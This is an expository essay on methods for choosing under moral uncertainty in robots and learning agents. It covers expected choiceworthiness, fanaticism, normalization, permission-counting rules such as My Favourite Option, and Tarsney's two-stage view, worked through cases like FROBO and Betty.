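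so FROBO goes right, against a theory with 99 percent of the credence. By the same calculation, deontology would decide the matter at any credence above about 0.011 percent.

Szabo and colleagues think it reasonable for a theory with a tiny credence to break the tie when two theories with equal credence disagree and exactly balance each other. Their formal definition of fanaticism therefore requires more than a single case in which a minority decides the outcome. A method is fanatical at a given level of credence if, for any set of theories and actions, someone could add theories with no more than that total credence that alone determine the whole ranking, even though the original theories would have produced a different one. The paper proves that MEC is fanatical at every level, however small.

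It also proposes two alternatives. The trimmed mean discards each action's highest and lowest scores, up to a chosen share of the credence at each end, and averages the rest. The highest median ranks actions by their middle score, weighted by credence. The table compares both with MEC and maximin, which ranks each action by the lowest score any theory gives it.

| Method | Left room | Right room | Choice |
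|---|---|---|---|
| MEC | −100.99 | −11.98 | right |
| Maximin | −10,000 | −1,000 | right |
| Trimmed mean (10 percent) | −1 | −2 | left |
| Highest median | −1 | −2 | left |

A trimmed mean resists domination by theories only up to the share it trims. Choosing the highest median is never fanatical, but Szabo and colleagues acknowledge a serious drawback, which is that a theory with more than half the credence always decides, whatever is at stake for the others. In the example with the penalty k, FROBO would go to the insulin under the median even if k were a trillion. They suggest a moderate amount of trimming as a compromise and leave the right amount to future work.

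Under maximin, a designer can reverse FROBO's choice by scoring obedience to a duty as a reward instead of scoring disobedience as a penalty. Szabo and colleagues describe an "optimistic" deontology that rewards obedience, scoring the left room 1,000 and the right room 2,000. It still ranks the right room higher, but its scores are never the lowest, so they don't affect maximin's choice, and FROBO goes left.

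How worrying the MEC result is depends on where the −10,000 came from. Szabo and colleagues describe deontology's scores as a numerical proxy for the force of its obligations, and say that nobody can simply normalize away the difference in magnitude. They point out that international law prohibits torture whatever the consequences. A rule like that should certainly count for a lot, but deontology dominates here at least partly because of how its obligations were encoded. With scores of −10 and −1, deontology would have the same preference, but FROBO would go left, because left would score −1.09 against −1.99.

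### Borda scores and variance normalization

If the scores are arbitrary, a designer might prefer a standard procedure for producing them. Tarsney's *Vive la Différence?* describes and criticizes a two-step procedure proposed by MacAskill.

The first step handles theories that only rank the options. An option's Borda score is the number of options the theory ranks below it, minus the number ranked above it. With two rooms, FROBO's rule scores the right room 1 and the left room −1.

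The second step, variance normalization, rescales each theory's scores so that every theory has the same variance, which is the average squared distance of its scores from their mean. The program then maximizes expected choiceworthiness as before. With only two options, each theory gives +1 to one and −1 to the other. Utilitarianism's 10 and 6 become 1 and −1, and a penalty of any size becomes −1 and 1, so k has no effect. At credences of 0.95 and 0.05, the left room has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.9 and the other room has −0.9, so the program chooses the left room.

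According to Tarsney, MacAskill defends Borda scores partly on the grounds that they treat every step in a ranking as equal. Borda is also the only method of turning ranks into points that has certain attractive properties, such as never selecting an option that would lose a one-to-one vote against every other. MacAskill argues that variance normalization gives each theory influence in proportion to its credence. This method places every theory at the same distance from a theory that is indifferent between all the options.

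Tarsney has three objections to adding structure that a theory lacks:

1. The added structure is arbitrary. Infinitely many sets of numbers fit any ranking, and nothing in the theory favors one of them.
2. Even the best version of the method gives implausible results, because it is extremely sensitive to irrelevant options.
3. The method is hard to extend beyond rankings and simple scores, for example to theories with infinite values or several dimensions of value.

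He gives little weight to the first, since a defender can always offer some justification for a particular choice of numbers. The second is the most serious for a robot, and FROBO's case illustrates it. Suppose FROBO can also retreat and save nothing. Utilitarianism scores the left room, the right room and retreating 10, 6 and 0. The rule ranks the right room first and the other two equal, so their Borda scores are −1, 2 and −1. After normalization, utilitarianism prefers the left room to the right by about 0.97, and the rule prefers the right room to the left by about 2.12. The rule therefore prevails if its credence is above roughly 0.31, whereas it would need more than 0.5 without the option to retreat. Neither theory recommends retreating, but adding that option can change which room FROBO chooses, and so whether the patient lives.

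Tarsney's own example has a million options and ten theories that only rank them. All ten agree that just a hundred options are worth considering. Nine of them also rank the bad options, while the tenth treats those as equally bad. He writes that the tenth theory's top-ranked option is guaranteed to win, even at a credence of 1 percent. The distortion is real, but that figure seems slightly too low. By his definitions, the tenth theory has about 58 times as much influence per unit of credence as each of the others over the choice between good options. If the other nine all ranked the good options in the reverse order, it would need a credence of about 1.7 percent to outweigh them. That is still an absurd amount of influence for a theory to gain by treating all bad options as equally bad.

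One reply is to normalize over all the options anyone could face, so that no single choice can distort the scale. Tarsney grants that sensitivity to other options is then arguably not a problem. But the variance over a set that large may not exist, and calculating it requires deciding how much weight to give each possible option. A robot with a limited job could compromise by normalizing over the situations it expects to meet, which is roughly what the first learning systems of this kind did.

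### Ecoffet and Lehman's learning agents

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) describe their work as the first concrete implementation of moral uncertainty. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Ecoffet and Lehman replace the single reward with a choiceworthiness score from each theory, and the program must find a compromise between the theories.

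The agents move around small grids that represent versions of the trolley problem. Utilitarianism scores an outcome by the number of people harmed. Deontology counts only harm the agent causes, and it scores pushing someone in front of the trolley lower than diverting the trolley. If X people are on the main track and one is on the sidetrack, diverting the trolley scores −1 under both theories, while doing nothing scores −X under utilitarianism and 0 under deontology.

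Doing nothing therefore has a perfect deontological score, however many people die. This scoring turns a prohibition into a small negative reward, and Ecoffet and Lehman show that changing the size of this penalty can change the agent's choice. If both theories have a credence of 0.5, an agent that uses MEC diverts the trolley when X is above 2. When they multiply the deontological scores by 10, the penalty for diverting becomes −10, and by the same formula the agent diverts only when X is above 11. They argue that there is no fact about which scale is correct, since both express the same preferences.

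Two voting rules are meant to give each theory influence in proportion to its credence, whatever the scale of its scores. In Nash voting, each theory has the same budget of votes, and the program scales the votes by credence. The program learns how to spend each theory's budget to that theory's advantage. In variance voting, the program divides each theory's scores by a measure of how much they typically vary across the situations the agent meets, then derives the votes from the results.

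Because the variance is calculated across many situations, a theory can still have a stronger vote in those where more is at stake. If we treat the trolley case as a single choice, with X varying evenly from 1 to 10, an agent with equal credences would divert the trolley when X is above about 6.2, and multiplying the deontological scores by 10 would not change this threshold. The real grid has more steps, so its threshold may be different. Under Nash voting, the theory with the higher credence wins, because each theory puts all its votes on the option it ranks highest. When an agent faces two trolley problems in a row, each theory saves some of its votes in case more is at stake in the second.

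A second experiment adds a compromise. The agent can push a large man onto the track, divert the trolley towards two people, or do nothing.

| Option | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert towards two people | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

Nash voting chooses either pushing or doing nothing, apart from minor training errors. Variance voting diverts the trolley when the credences are fairly close. If each theory permits only its top option, the two permitted sets don't overlap and neither includes diverting, so diverting would get no votes in a count of permissions. But when X is above 2, no other option is better than diverting by both theories, so diverting doesn't go against a preference the theories share, as FROBO's trip to the right-hand room does in the weak Pareto example.

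Variance voting has the sensitivity that Tarsney objects to. Ecoffet and Lehman add a "doomsday" action, which utilitarianism scores −300 and deontology −10. No agent ever chooses it, but adding it makes the agent do nothing in many cases where it would otherwise have diverted the trolley. Most of utilitarianism's voting power now goes against doomsday, which leaves little for the trolley decision. Nash voting isn't affected by the added action.

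Another problem appears only when decisions come in sequence. In one grid, the agent has to lie to a guard before it can push the large man. The lie carries no penalty under utilitarianism and a small one under deontology. With an ordinary learning method, the agent often lies and then doesn't push anyone, which is worse than doing nothing by deontological standards and no better by utilitarian ones. The utilitarian part votes for the lie because its scores are calculated as if it will also control the next step, but the deontological part outvotes it there. Ecoffet and Lehman fix this by training each theory's scores on what the combined agent will actually do.

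The number of modules can also change the outcome. Suppose the program scales the budgets by credence instead of the votes, and a vote's strength is the square root of the budget spent on it. Deontology, with a credence of 0.4, then has a vote of 0.63 and loses to utilitarianism, which has a credence of 0.6 and a vote of 0.77. If deontology is split into two equally credible variants with identical preferences, each has a vote of 0.45, and together they outvote utilitarianism. Ecoffet and Lehman scale the votes themselves to prevent this.

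These experiments are demonstrations on tiny grids, with one training run per variant. Where results were unstable, Ecoffet and Lehman chose the plot they considered most representative. But the problems with scale follow from the formulas, so bigger environments won't remove them. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still warns that compressing ethical requirements into a single objective can mask trade-offs.

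### Scores from language models

Ecoffet and Lehman wrote their scores by hand, which is feasible for a few trolley problems but not for a robot that encounters new situations every day. Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, get them from a language model. They first train an agent to do its task by reinforcement learning, then train it further with feedback from the language model instead of human feedback. The model evaluates the agent's possible actions from several moral perspectives, including consequentialist and deontological ones, and gives each action a belief value. The system combines these values into probabilities, which also serve as a reward for the agent.

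The numbers then share a scale, but they don't measure choiceworthiness. Like HERA's degrees of belief in permissibility, belief values don't show how much is at stake. Stealing a pen and killing a patient could get the same low value under deontology, because the value reflects only how likely it is that deontology forbids each act. No theory can dominate by assigning enormous stakes to an act, because belief values have an upper limit.

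The values also come from a model's impression of each theory, so any errors in that impression affect them. Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues note in *Dropouts in Confidence* that studies have found language models' answers to be overconfident. If a model reports 0.95 where 0.6 would be justified, the combined score will show a firm moral verdict that neither the theory nor the evidence supports. The model's separate scores under five theories aren't independent either, since a misreading of the situation can affect them all.

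*MoralReason* (2025) uses language models and several ethical theories without adding up scores. Each scenario has one correct action under each theory. In one scenario, that action is killing an enemy combatant under utilitarianism, but the alternative under both deontology and virtue ethics. Each training session teaches a language model to follow one theory. The model receives one reward for choosing that theory's action and another for using keywords associated with the theory's reasoning.

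These rewards are also scores, but they measure how well the model imitates a theory, not how strongly the theory favors the action. A model can earn the keyword reward by mentioning duty without reasoning about it. Because the data list a single action for each theory, they preserve the disagreement about the combatant. But the format can't record that a theory permits both actions, so a difference in strictness would appear as either full agreement or a conflict.

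## Choosing by the weight of theories that permit an option: Betty's case

A system can avoid inventing scores by using only the list of options each module permits. For each option, it can add up the credences of the theories that permit it, then choose the option with the highest total. In his 2021 paper, Tarsney examines this method and a rival that uses numbers where the theories supply them.

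Tarsney's paper is about structural diversity, his term for the way theories differ in the form of their assessments as well as the content. A rule for combining theories may suit one form but not another. Expected choiceworthiness is undefined for a theory that only ranks the options, because one cannot multiply a position in a ranking by a probability. Counting permissions can be applied to a theory with numerical values, but it ignores how far one option falls short of another. Tarsney says that a rule covers a theory if it can be applied to the theory and responds to the information the theory gives. Most of the plausible rules cover only some of the theories a person might find credible.

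Ethical theories can evaluate options in forms other than rankings and simple scores. Some might allow infinite values, or give each option two values and use the second only to break ties in the first. An extreme libertarian might think morality consists entirely of prohibitions and doesn't distinguish among options that break none of them. Tarsney suspects that common-sense morality has a mixture of forms. It allows quite precise comparisons between helping ten people and helping twenty, but only rough ones between the values of two works of art, and it doesn't treat punishing an innocent person as just a large negative value.

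### Two hypotheses about what theories share

Tarsney considers two hypotheses about what all these theories have in common. Universal Binary Structure holds that the essential task of a moral theory is to divide the options in each choice into permissible and impermissible ones. Universal Ordinal Structure holds that the essential task is to rank the options.

The binary and ordinal hypotheses may not be real rivals, because either output can be converted into the other. A ranking of finitely many options gives a permitted set if only the top options are permissible, and a permitted set gives a ranking with two levels. The ordinal hypothesis is stronger if it requires a ranking with many levels, or one that stays the same when other options are added or removed. Tarsney doesn't choose between the hypotheses, but he finds the binary one plausible because a theory is supposed to specify what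 people should do.

Scalar consequentialists reject that reason, since they think options are only better or worse. Tarsney tries to include them by using "permissible" in a very thin sense. In this sense, a theory permits an option if someone certain of the theory could choose that option without any failure of practical rationality, such as acting against her own better judgment.

The doctor can travel to the village, send medicine or do nothing, with values of 10, 9 and 0. Suppose she is certain of scalar consequentialism and sends the medicine. If the theory covers all her reasons, she believes she had more reason to travel. Her choice then looks irrational, so only travelling is permissible in the thin sense, and the scalar module has the same permitted set as a maximizing one. But Norcross's theory is about morality, and the doctor may also have reasons of her own to avoid a dangerous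 journey. If those reasons can outweigh the moral ones, she could rationally send the medicine or even do nothing.

Tarsney can reply that he uses "theory" to mean a view that settles all questions about an agent's reasons, so a purely moral theory has to be completed before anyone can apply the test to it. Completing the theory this way lets a designer include a scalar module in a count, but it doesn't show that the scalar view forbids anything.

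The thin sense also fits badly with moral dilemmas. Tarsney's formal definition of a theory requires it to permit at least one option in every choice. A module that forbids Sophie to save either child, and also forbids her to refuse to choose, fails this requirement. Yet someone who believed that all three options were wrong would not obviously be irrational to save one child. Her choice could then be permissible in the thin sense and forbidden in the ordinary one, and a system that used one label for both senses would not record that she faced a dilemma.

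### My Favourite Option

The rule that adds up permissions is called My Favourite Option, a name that Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, traces to a paper he wrote with Olle Torpman. The weight of an option a is

W(a) = Σ c(t), summed over every theory t that permits a,

where c(t) is again the credence in theory t. The agent chooses an option with the highest weight. If exactly one of the theories is true, W(a) is the probability that a is permissible.

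Tarsney compares the rule to approval voting, in which voters may approve as many candidates as they like and the candidate with the most approvals wins. Each theory counts as a voter that approves every option it permits, with its approvals weighted by its credence. If every theory permits exactly one option, the rule becomes plurality voting. Human voters can approve fewer candidates for tactical reasons, but a theory's content determines which options it permits.

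The method for finding each permitted set still matters. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, provisionally count an option as permissible only if no other option is more choiceworthy. Under this simplifying assumption, a satisficing module in the doctor's case would approve only travelling, even though its theory also permits sending medicine.

The rule does well when one theory is stricter than another. In an example from MacAskill and Ord, Jane can order foie gras or a vegetarian risotto, and would enjoy them equally. She has high credence in a view on which animal welfare doesn't matter, which permits both meals, and some credence in a view that favors the risotto. If the credences are 0.6 and 0.4, the risotto has a weight of 1 and the foie gras 0.6, so she should order the risotto. This seems right, since neither view counts against it.

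But the strict theory would also determine the choice at a credence of 0.01. MacAskill and Ord discuss the worry that this makes morality too demanding. Peter Singer argues that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the global poor. Almost everyone agrees that giving is at least permissible, so on a simple count, any credence in Singer's conclusion makes giving the better choice. MacAskill and Ord reply that this list of views is incomplete. Someone who rejects Singer's argument should find it at least somewhat plausible that she has most reason, overall, to keep the money for herself or her family. Once this view is included, My Favourite Option favors giving only if she has more credence in Singer's view than in this one.

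### Permission thresholds

Tarsney mentions another way to make the rule less demanding, which is to let the agent choose any option whose weight is above some threshold or close enough to the highest. Both versions depend on theories that have no effect on My Favourite Option itself.

Suppose a theory with a credence of 0.4 permits options X, Y and Z, a second with 0.35 permits only X, and a third with 0.25 permits only Y. The table also shows the weights after the designer removes the first theory and rescales the other credences so that they add up to 1.

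| Option | With the permissive theory | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Y | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| Z | 0.40 | 0 |

X wins whether or not the permissive theory is included. If an option has weight w among the other theories, adding a theory that permits everything, with credence q, changes the option's weight to q + (1 − q)w. This preserves the order of the options but raises their weights. With a threshold of 0.7, X passes only if the permissive theory is included. If that theory had a credence above 0.7, every option would pass, even one that all the other theories forbid. Adding the theory also shrinks the gaps between options, here from about 0.17 to 0.10 between X and Y, so Y could become "close enough" to X.

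A designer who uses My Favourite Option can therefore record an abstaining module as permitting everything without changing the choice. If she uses a threshold instead, doing this could let a robot do something it should not.

Thresholds also cause problems when an agent makes several choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes this for rules that limit the risk of breaking a moral constraint. In a case by Frank Jackson and Michael Smith, two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and a marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier. He may kill a deliberate attacker but not an innocent person, and he doesn't know whether each skier is an attacker or innocent. The risk of killing an innocent person may be below the limit for each shot but above it for the two shots together. The rule then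 permits each shot on its own but forbids taking both.

The same thing can happen with permissions. Suppose a robot may do anything with a weight above 0.9. One theory, with a credence of 0.08, forbids its first task, and another with the same credence forbids its second. Each task has a weight of 0.92, so each is allowed. But if each theory also forbids any plan that includes the task it forbids, doing both has a weight of only 0.84, which is below the threshold.

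### Betty's choice

In Tarsney's main example, Betty is on a rooftop with a bazooka. Someone has sabotaged the brakes of Carl's truck, and it is heading for five people trapped in an alley. Betty can save them only by destroying the truck, which would kill Carl, who has done nothing wrong. It would also destroy the truck's cargo of twelve priceless artworks and the only copy of a recently discovered Beethoven symphony.

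Betty has some credence in four theories. Hedonism counts only pleasure and suffering. Pluralism counts these in the same way but also gives value to art. The other two are deontological and differ on killing an innocent person who threatens others. In this case, one permits only killing Carl, and the other permits only not killing him.

Tarsney assumes that each death removes 20 units of pleasure and that losing the art removes another 10. Under pluralism, losing the art also removes 200 units of aesthetic value, each worth as much as a unit of pleasure. Killing Carl therefore has a value of −20 − 10 = −30 under hedonism and −230 under pluralism. Letting the five die has a value of −100 under both.

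| Theory | Credence | Kill Carl | Don't kill him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 0.30 | −30 | −100 |
| Pluralism | 0.30 | −230 | −100 |
| Deontology, requires killing | 0.25 | permitted | forbidden |
| Deontology, forbids killing | 0.15 | forbidden | permitted |

If both consequentialist theories maximize, each of the four theories permits exactly one option. Hedonism and the first deontological theory permit killing, with a combined credence of 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55. Pluralism and the second deontological theory permit refraining, with 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45. My Favourite Option therefore requires Betty to kill Carl.

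Tarsney recommends combining the two consequentialist theories first, because they use the same units:

- killing: 0.3 × (−30) + 0.3 × (−230) = −78
- not killing: 0.3 × (−100) + 0.3 × (−100) = −60

The consequentialist theories as a group favor not killing, and the group counts as a single theory with a credence of 0.6. Adding the second deontological theory's 0.15 gives not killing a weight of 0.75. Killing has only the first deontological theory's 0.25, so Betty should not kill Carl.

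Both calculations use the same theories and credences. The result changes because hedonism's 0.30 now counts towards refraining. Hedonism still forbids refraining, so the probability that refraining is permissible remains 0.45. A system that reported 0.75 as its confidence that refraining was permissible would mislead its users, and refraining would wrongly appear to meet a threshold of 0.5.

The grouped count can also change abruptly. If losing the art meant a loss of 139 units of aesthetic value instead of 200, the group would very slightly favor killing, which would have a weight of 0.85. At 141 units, that weight would fall to 0.25. Counting theory by theory also produces a jump, at 70 units, where pluralism's verdict changes, but the weight shifts only by pluralism's own credence.

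### What permissions leave out

Tarsney's argument for combining the theories first rests on an example with more extreme stakes. In it, Alice is choosing between two options and is almost certain that some form of maximizing consequentialism is true.

| Theory | Credence | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | 0.49 | 0 | 1 |
| Pluralism | 0.49 | 100 | 0 |
| Non-consequentialism | 0.02 | worse | better |

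Option 2 has a weight of 0.51 and option 1 has 0.49, so My Favourite Option recommends option 2. Yet choosing option 2 loses 100 units according to pluralism and gains only one according to hedonism. The choice therefore depends on a theory with a credence of 0.02, though the other two are far more credible, and no information about how much is at stake is used. If Alice first combines the two consequentialist theories, option 1 has an expected value of 49 and option 2 has 0.49, so option 1 is chosen because the group has a credence of 0.98.

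This argument requires comparing values across theories. Gustafsson objects to such comparisons in general because moral theories don't usually specify an exchange rate between their own units and those of other theories. His objection is weaker in Alice's case than in most, because hedonism and pluralism agree about pleasure and disagree only about whether anything else has value. That agreement is a natural reason to give a unit of pleasure the same value in both.

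Permissions can also exclude a sensible compromise. In a case from MacAskill and Ord, Susan has one dose of a drug for two dying patients, a human and a chimpanzee. She thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts as much as a human's and that it doesn't count at all. If she gives the whole dose to the human, the human has a welfare of 50 and the chimpanzee dies. If she gives it all to the chimpanzee, the chimpanzee has a welfare of 100 and the human dies. If she splits it, each has a welfare of 49.

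| Option | Chimpanzees don't count | Chimpanzees count fully | Weight of permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the human | 50 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Split the dose | 49 | 98 | 0 |
| All to the chimpanzee | 0 | 100 | 0.5 |

Splitting the dose is slightly wrong on both views, so its weight is zero, but it is the only option that is not seriously wrong on either. MacAskill and Ord conclude that an option can be the right choice under uncertainty even if the agent is certain that it is morally wrong. A system that first discards every option that no module permits will never consider splitting the dose.

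Both cases compare the sizes of values across theories, so someone who rejects such comparisons can dismiss them. Tarsney has another argument that avoids this objection. An agent faces three choices in a row and has equal credence in three theories. In each choice, two theories slightly favor one option and the third strongly favors the other. The three numbers in each cell of the table are the values according to theories 1, 2 and 3.

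| Choice | Option that two theories permit | Option that one theory permits |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 10 |
| Second | 0, 1, 1 | 10, 0, 0 |
| Third | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 10, 0 |
| Total | 2, 2, 2 | 10, 10, 10 |

My Favourite Option always picks the option in the middle column, which has a weight of two thirds. The agent ends up with a total value of 2 according to every theory, when another sequence of choices would have given her 10 according to every theory. Each theory ranks the other sequence higher, so we can tell that hers is worse without comparing values between theories. The example assumes that each theory values a sequence by adding up the values of its parts.

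The agent could try to avoid the loss by counting permissions for whole plans. Each theory's best plan combines the option worth 10 by that theory with the two worth 1, for a total of 12 by its own standard and 1 by each of the others. Each theory would therefore permit a different plan, and the three plans would tie at one third each. The plan worth 2 by every theory would no longer win, but no theory would permit the plan worth 10 by every theory.

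A related problem can arise from a series of swaps. MacAskill and Ord imagine Ursula, who has almost equal credence in three theories that assign these values:

| Theory | Credence | A | B | C | A′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0.33 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Theory 2 | 0.33 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Theory 3 | 0.34 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Ursula starts with A. She accepts an offer to swap it for B because two theories favor the swap. She then swaps B for C and C for A′, each time because a different pair of theories favors the swap. A′ is one unit worse than A according to every theory, and a longer series of swaps could leave her even worse off.

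Tarsney also asks why anyone should ignore stakes when uncertain about morality but not when uncertain about facts. If people always chose the option most likely to be best, someone who thought her coffee had a 0.49 chance of containing a deadly poison would drink it. HERA's belief in an action's permissibility has the same fault because it doesn't account for stakes. MacAskill and Ord point out that the agent may not even know which kind of uncertainty she has. In their example, Sophie is certain that she shouldn't eat a person but doesn't know whether a chicken is one. She can't tell whether her uncertainty is factual, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about what makes something a person. It would be odd if she had to find out before deciding whether to eat chicken.

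### The two-stage view

Tarsney turns Betty's second calculation into a general method. It has three steps:

1. Find the best combining rule for each theory, given the information that the theory provides.
2. Combine the theories that share a rule, using that rule.
3. Combine the results with the remaining theories, using a rule that needs only what all theories share.

If all the theories share only a division of options into permissible and impermissible, the last step uses the rule My Favourite Option. The method is meant to use all the relevant information the theories supply without making any up. It uses the verdicts of deontological theories without requiring scores, while still allowing for consequentialist theories on which one choice matters more than another.

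It also avoids the worst result in the three-choice example. If the theories' units are comparable as written, the agent takes the option worth 10 each time. If a unit of theory 3 is worth a hundred units of the others, she takes that theory's preferred option each time, for totals of 1, 1 and 12. These totals are uneven, but no other sequence is better by every theory. Tarsney notes that the comparison between theories has to stay the same across all three choices. If a system rescaled the values separately for each choice, it could produce the worst result again.

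Critics may say that the grouping is arbitrary, and Betty's case shows how much depends on it. The table gives the result of each possible grouping of the consequentialist pair and the deontological pair. When the deontological theories are combined, they permit killing because the one that requires killing has the higher credence.

| Theories combined first | Weight for killing | Weight for not killing |
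|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Consequentialist pair | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Deontological pair | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Both pairs | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Each group's whole credence goes to the option the group favors, much as most American states give all their electoral votes to one candidate. Credence in a group's minority theories therefore counts toward an option those theories don't favor.

Tarsney says he once favored a version with an indefinite number of stages, but changed his mind because the order is hard to define. He thinks the two-stage version largely answers the charge, since theories belong together only if they share a best rule. This gives a reason to prefer the second row of the table. Adding up expected values uses the consequentialist theories' numbers. Combining the deontological theories early would use no extra information, because their best rule is the one the last step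 applies anyway.

But he leaves open what makes a rule best for a theory. It might depend only on the theory's structure, or also on the theory's attitude to risk. Suppose attitudes to risk do matter, and Betty's pluralism is risk-averse while her hedonism is not. The two theories then have different best rules, so Betty has to count them separately, and she should kill Carl, by 0.55 to 0.45. Her choice involves no risk about the facts, so whether Carl lives would depend on a disagreement that is irrelevant to his case. The structural criterion avoids this result, and it seems the better choice for a designer who has to state the groups in advance.

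### Updating Consistency

MacAskill's more precise objection relies on a condition he calls Updating Consistency, which he thinks any method of combining theories should satisfy. Suppose the method selects an option that is best according to some theory. If the agent then becomes more confident in that theory, and the ratios between her other credences stay the same, the method should still select that option.

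Tarsney reproduces an example in which grouping theories violates this condition. Theory R only ranks the options, while M and N assign values on a common scale. The agent begins with no credence in M.

| Theory | Credence before | Credence after | Option X | Option Y | Option Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 4/7 | 4/9 | first | second | third |
| M | 0 | 2/9 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| N | 3/7 | 3/9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

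At first, X wins because R has more than half the credence. The agent then becomes more confident in M, which ranks X best. M and N now form a group in which X has an expected value of 40/9, Y has 50/9 and Z has 60/9. The group has a credence of 5/9 and favors Z, so Z wins. New evidence for a theory that favors X has made X lose. If the agent counted permissions theory by theory, X would have a weight of 6/9 and win easily.

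Tarsney replies that MacAskill's own method has the same problem, and so do most others. Suppose M and N are really one theory applied to two possible states of the world, in one of which X has the best consequences and in the other Z does. Nearly everyone who writes about moral uncertainty would first work out what the theory recommends given both possibilities, and only then combine it with R. That calculation is the same as the one above, so it produces the same reversal. (The example needs the agent's beliefs about morality and about the facts to be linked in a particular way, which he considers unusual but possible.)

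MacAskill could avoid this by taking a single expectation over every combination of a theory and a state of the world. But this would override any theory that has its own attitude to risk, and it would require a common scale for all theories that doesn't come from a statistical method such as variance normalization. Tarsney shows why with another example, in which the first two theories are comparable with each other but not with the third.

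| Theory | Credence before | Credence after | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 3/10 | 1 | 0 | −1,000,000,000 |
| Second | 4/7 | 4/10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 3/7 | 3/10 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

At first, option 1 wins because the second theory is more credible than the third. The agent then becomes more confident in the first theory, which also favors option 1. But the enormous loss from option 3 now accounts for most of the spread of values under the first two theories, so normalizing that spread leaves almost no difference between options 1 and 2 under those theories. Option 2 therefore wins, even though the theories that favor option 1 now have a combined credence of 0.7.

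Tarsney's reply shows that Updating Consistency is no reason to prefer MacAskill's method to the two-stage view. It doesn't show that the violation is harmless, and a designer would have trouble explaining to users why evidence for the theory that most strongly supports an option made the system reject that option. Counting permissions separately for every combination of a theory and a state of the world always satisfies the condition, but this rule recommends drinking the coffee.

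### Later responses

Gustafsson has since found a problem for every method he considers that avoids comparing values across theories. Suppose an agent has equal credence in two theories and is about to read a paper that will raise her credence in one of them to 0.6. Whichever theory the paper supports, she will then choose between a safe option, worth 4 according to both theories, and a risky one, worth 5 according to the theory the paper supports and 1 according to the other.

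Under My Favourite Option, Betty should take the risky option after reading the paper, whichever theory it supports. If the first theory is true, the paper has a 0.6 chance of supporting it and a 0.4 chance of misleading her. The expected value of her plan by that theory is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, less than the 4 she would get by always taking the safe option. The figures for the second theory are the same. She therefore follows a plan that she knows in advance has a lower expected value than the safe option by both theories.

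The two-stage view avoids the problem if the theories are comparable on the given scale. Once Betty has read the paper, the risky option has an expected value of 3.4 and the safe one has 4, so she chooses the safe one. If the theories are not comparable and the system falls back on counting permissions, it has the same problem. Gustafsson argues that methods without such comparisons can avoid the problem only by letting a choice depend on options that are no longer available.

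Comparing stakes brings back the problem of fanaticism, the subject of *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker, 2024). The two-stage view limits this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose Betty moves a credence of 0.001 from her first deontological theory to another consequentialist theory, on which killing Carl loses nothing and sparing him loses 100,000 units. If this theory belongs to the consequentialist group, the group's value for sparing Carl falls from −60 to −160, while its value for killing him stays at −78. A theory that Betty considers almost certainly false thus makes the whole group, including hedonism and pluralism, count towards killing Carl, which now has a weight of 0.85.

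### Views that avoid aggregation

Some philosophers deny that anyone has to combine theories. According to one view, which Tarsney calls first-order normative externalism, people should act on the true moral theory, including when their evidence supports another. Even if this view is right about what people ought to do, it doesn't help a designer who doesn't know which theory is true.

Another view, My Favourite Theory, is to follow the single theory with the highest credence. It needs no common scale, but the result can depend on how finely someone divides the theories. In an example from MacAskill and Ord, Sophie has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a non-consequentialist theory, so she follows utilitarianism. She then learns that there are two slightly different versions of utilitarianism and gives each 0.3. Now she has to follow the non-consequentialist theory, though both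 versions of utilitarianism still agree about what she should do. My Favourite Option avoids this problem because the two versions add their credences to the same option. Gustafsson, who had defended My Favourite Theory, thinks a suitable principle for individuating theories can meet the objection, but he now rejects the view because it fails the example in the new paper in the same way as My Favourite Option.

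In Betty's case, My Favourite Theory gives no single answer because hedonism and pluralism tie with a credence of 0.30 each. *Rationality and Moral Risk* (Tarsney, 2017) proposes a coarser version that follows the most credible class of comparable theories. Betty would then follow the two consequentialist theories and spare Carl, but she would ignore the deontological theories despite their combined credence of 0.40. Tarsney later described this version as more than a little ad hoc.

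A stricter approach is to allow only theories with a certain structure. Hänni and Popper (2023) argue in a draft that, for a single decision, any rational procedure makes the same choices as one that maximizes a weighted sum of the theories' choiceworthiness. If they are right, Betty can't leave her deontological theories as bare permissions, because the sum needs a number from each theory. Suppose each deontological theory assigns a loss of d to the option it forbids and zero to the other. With credences as the weights, killing Carl totals −78 − 0.15d and sparing him totals −60 − 0.25d. Betty should spare him if d is below 180, the loss of pleasure from nine deaths, and kill him if d is above it. Neither deontological theory determines whether d is above or below 180.
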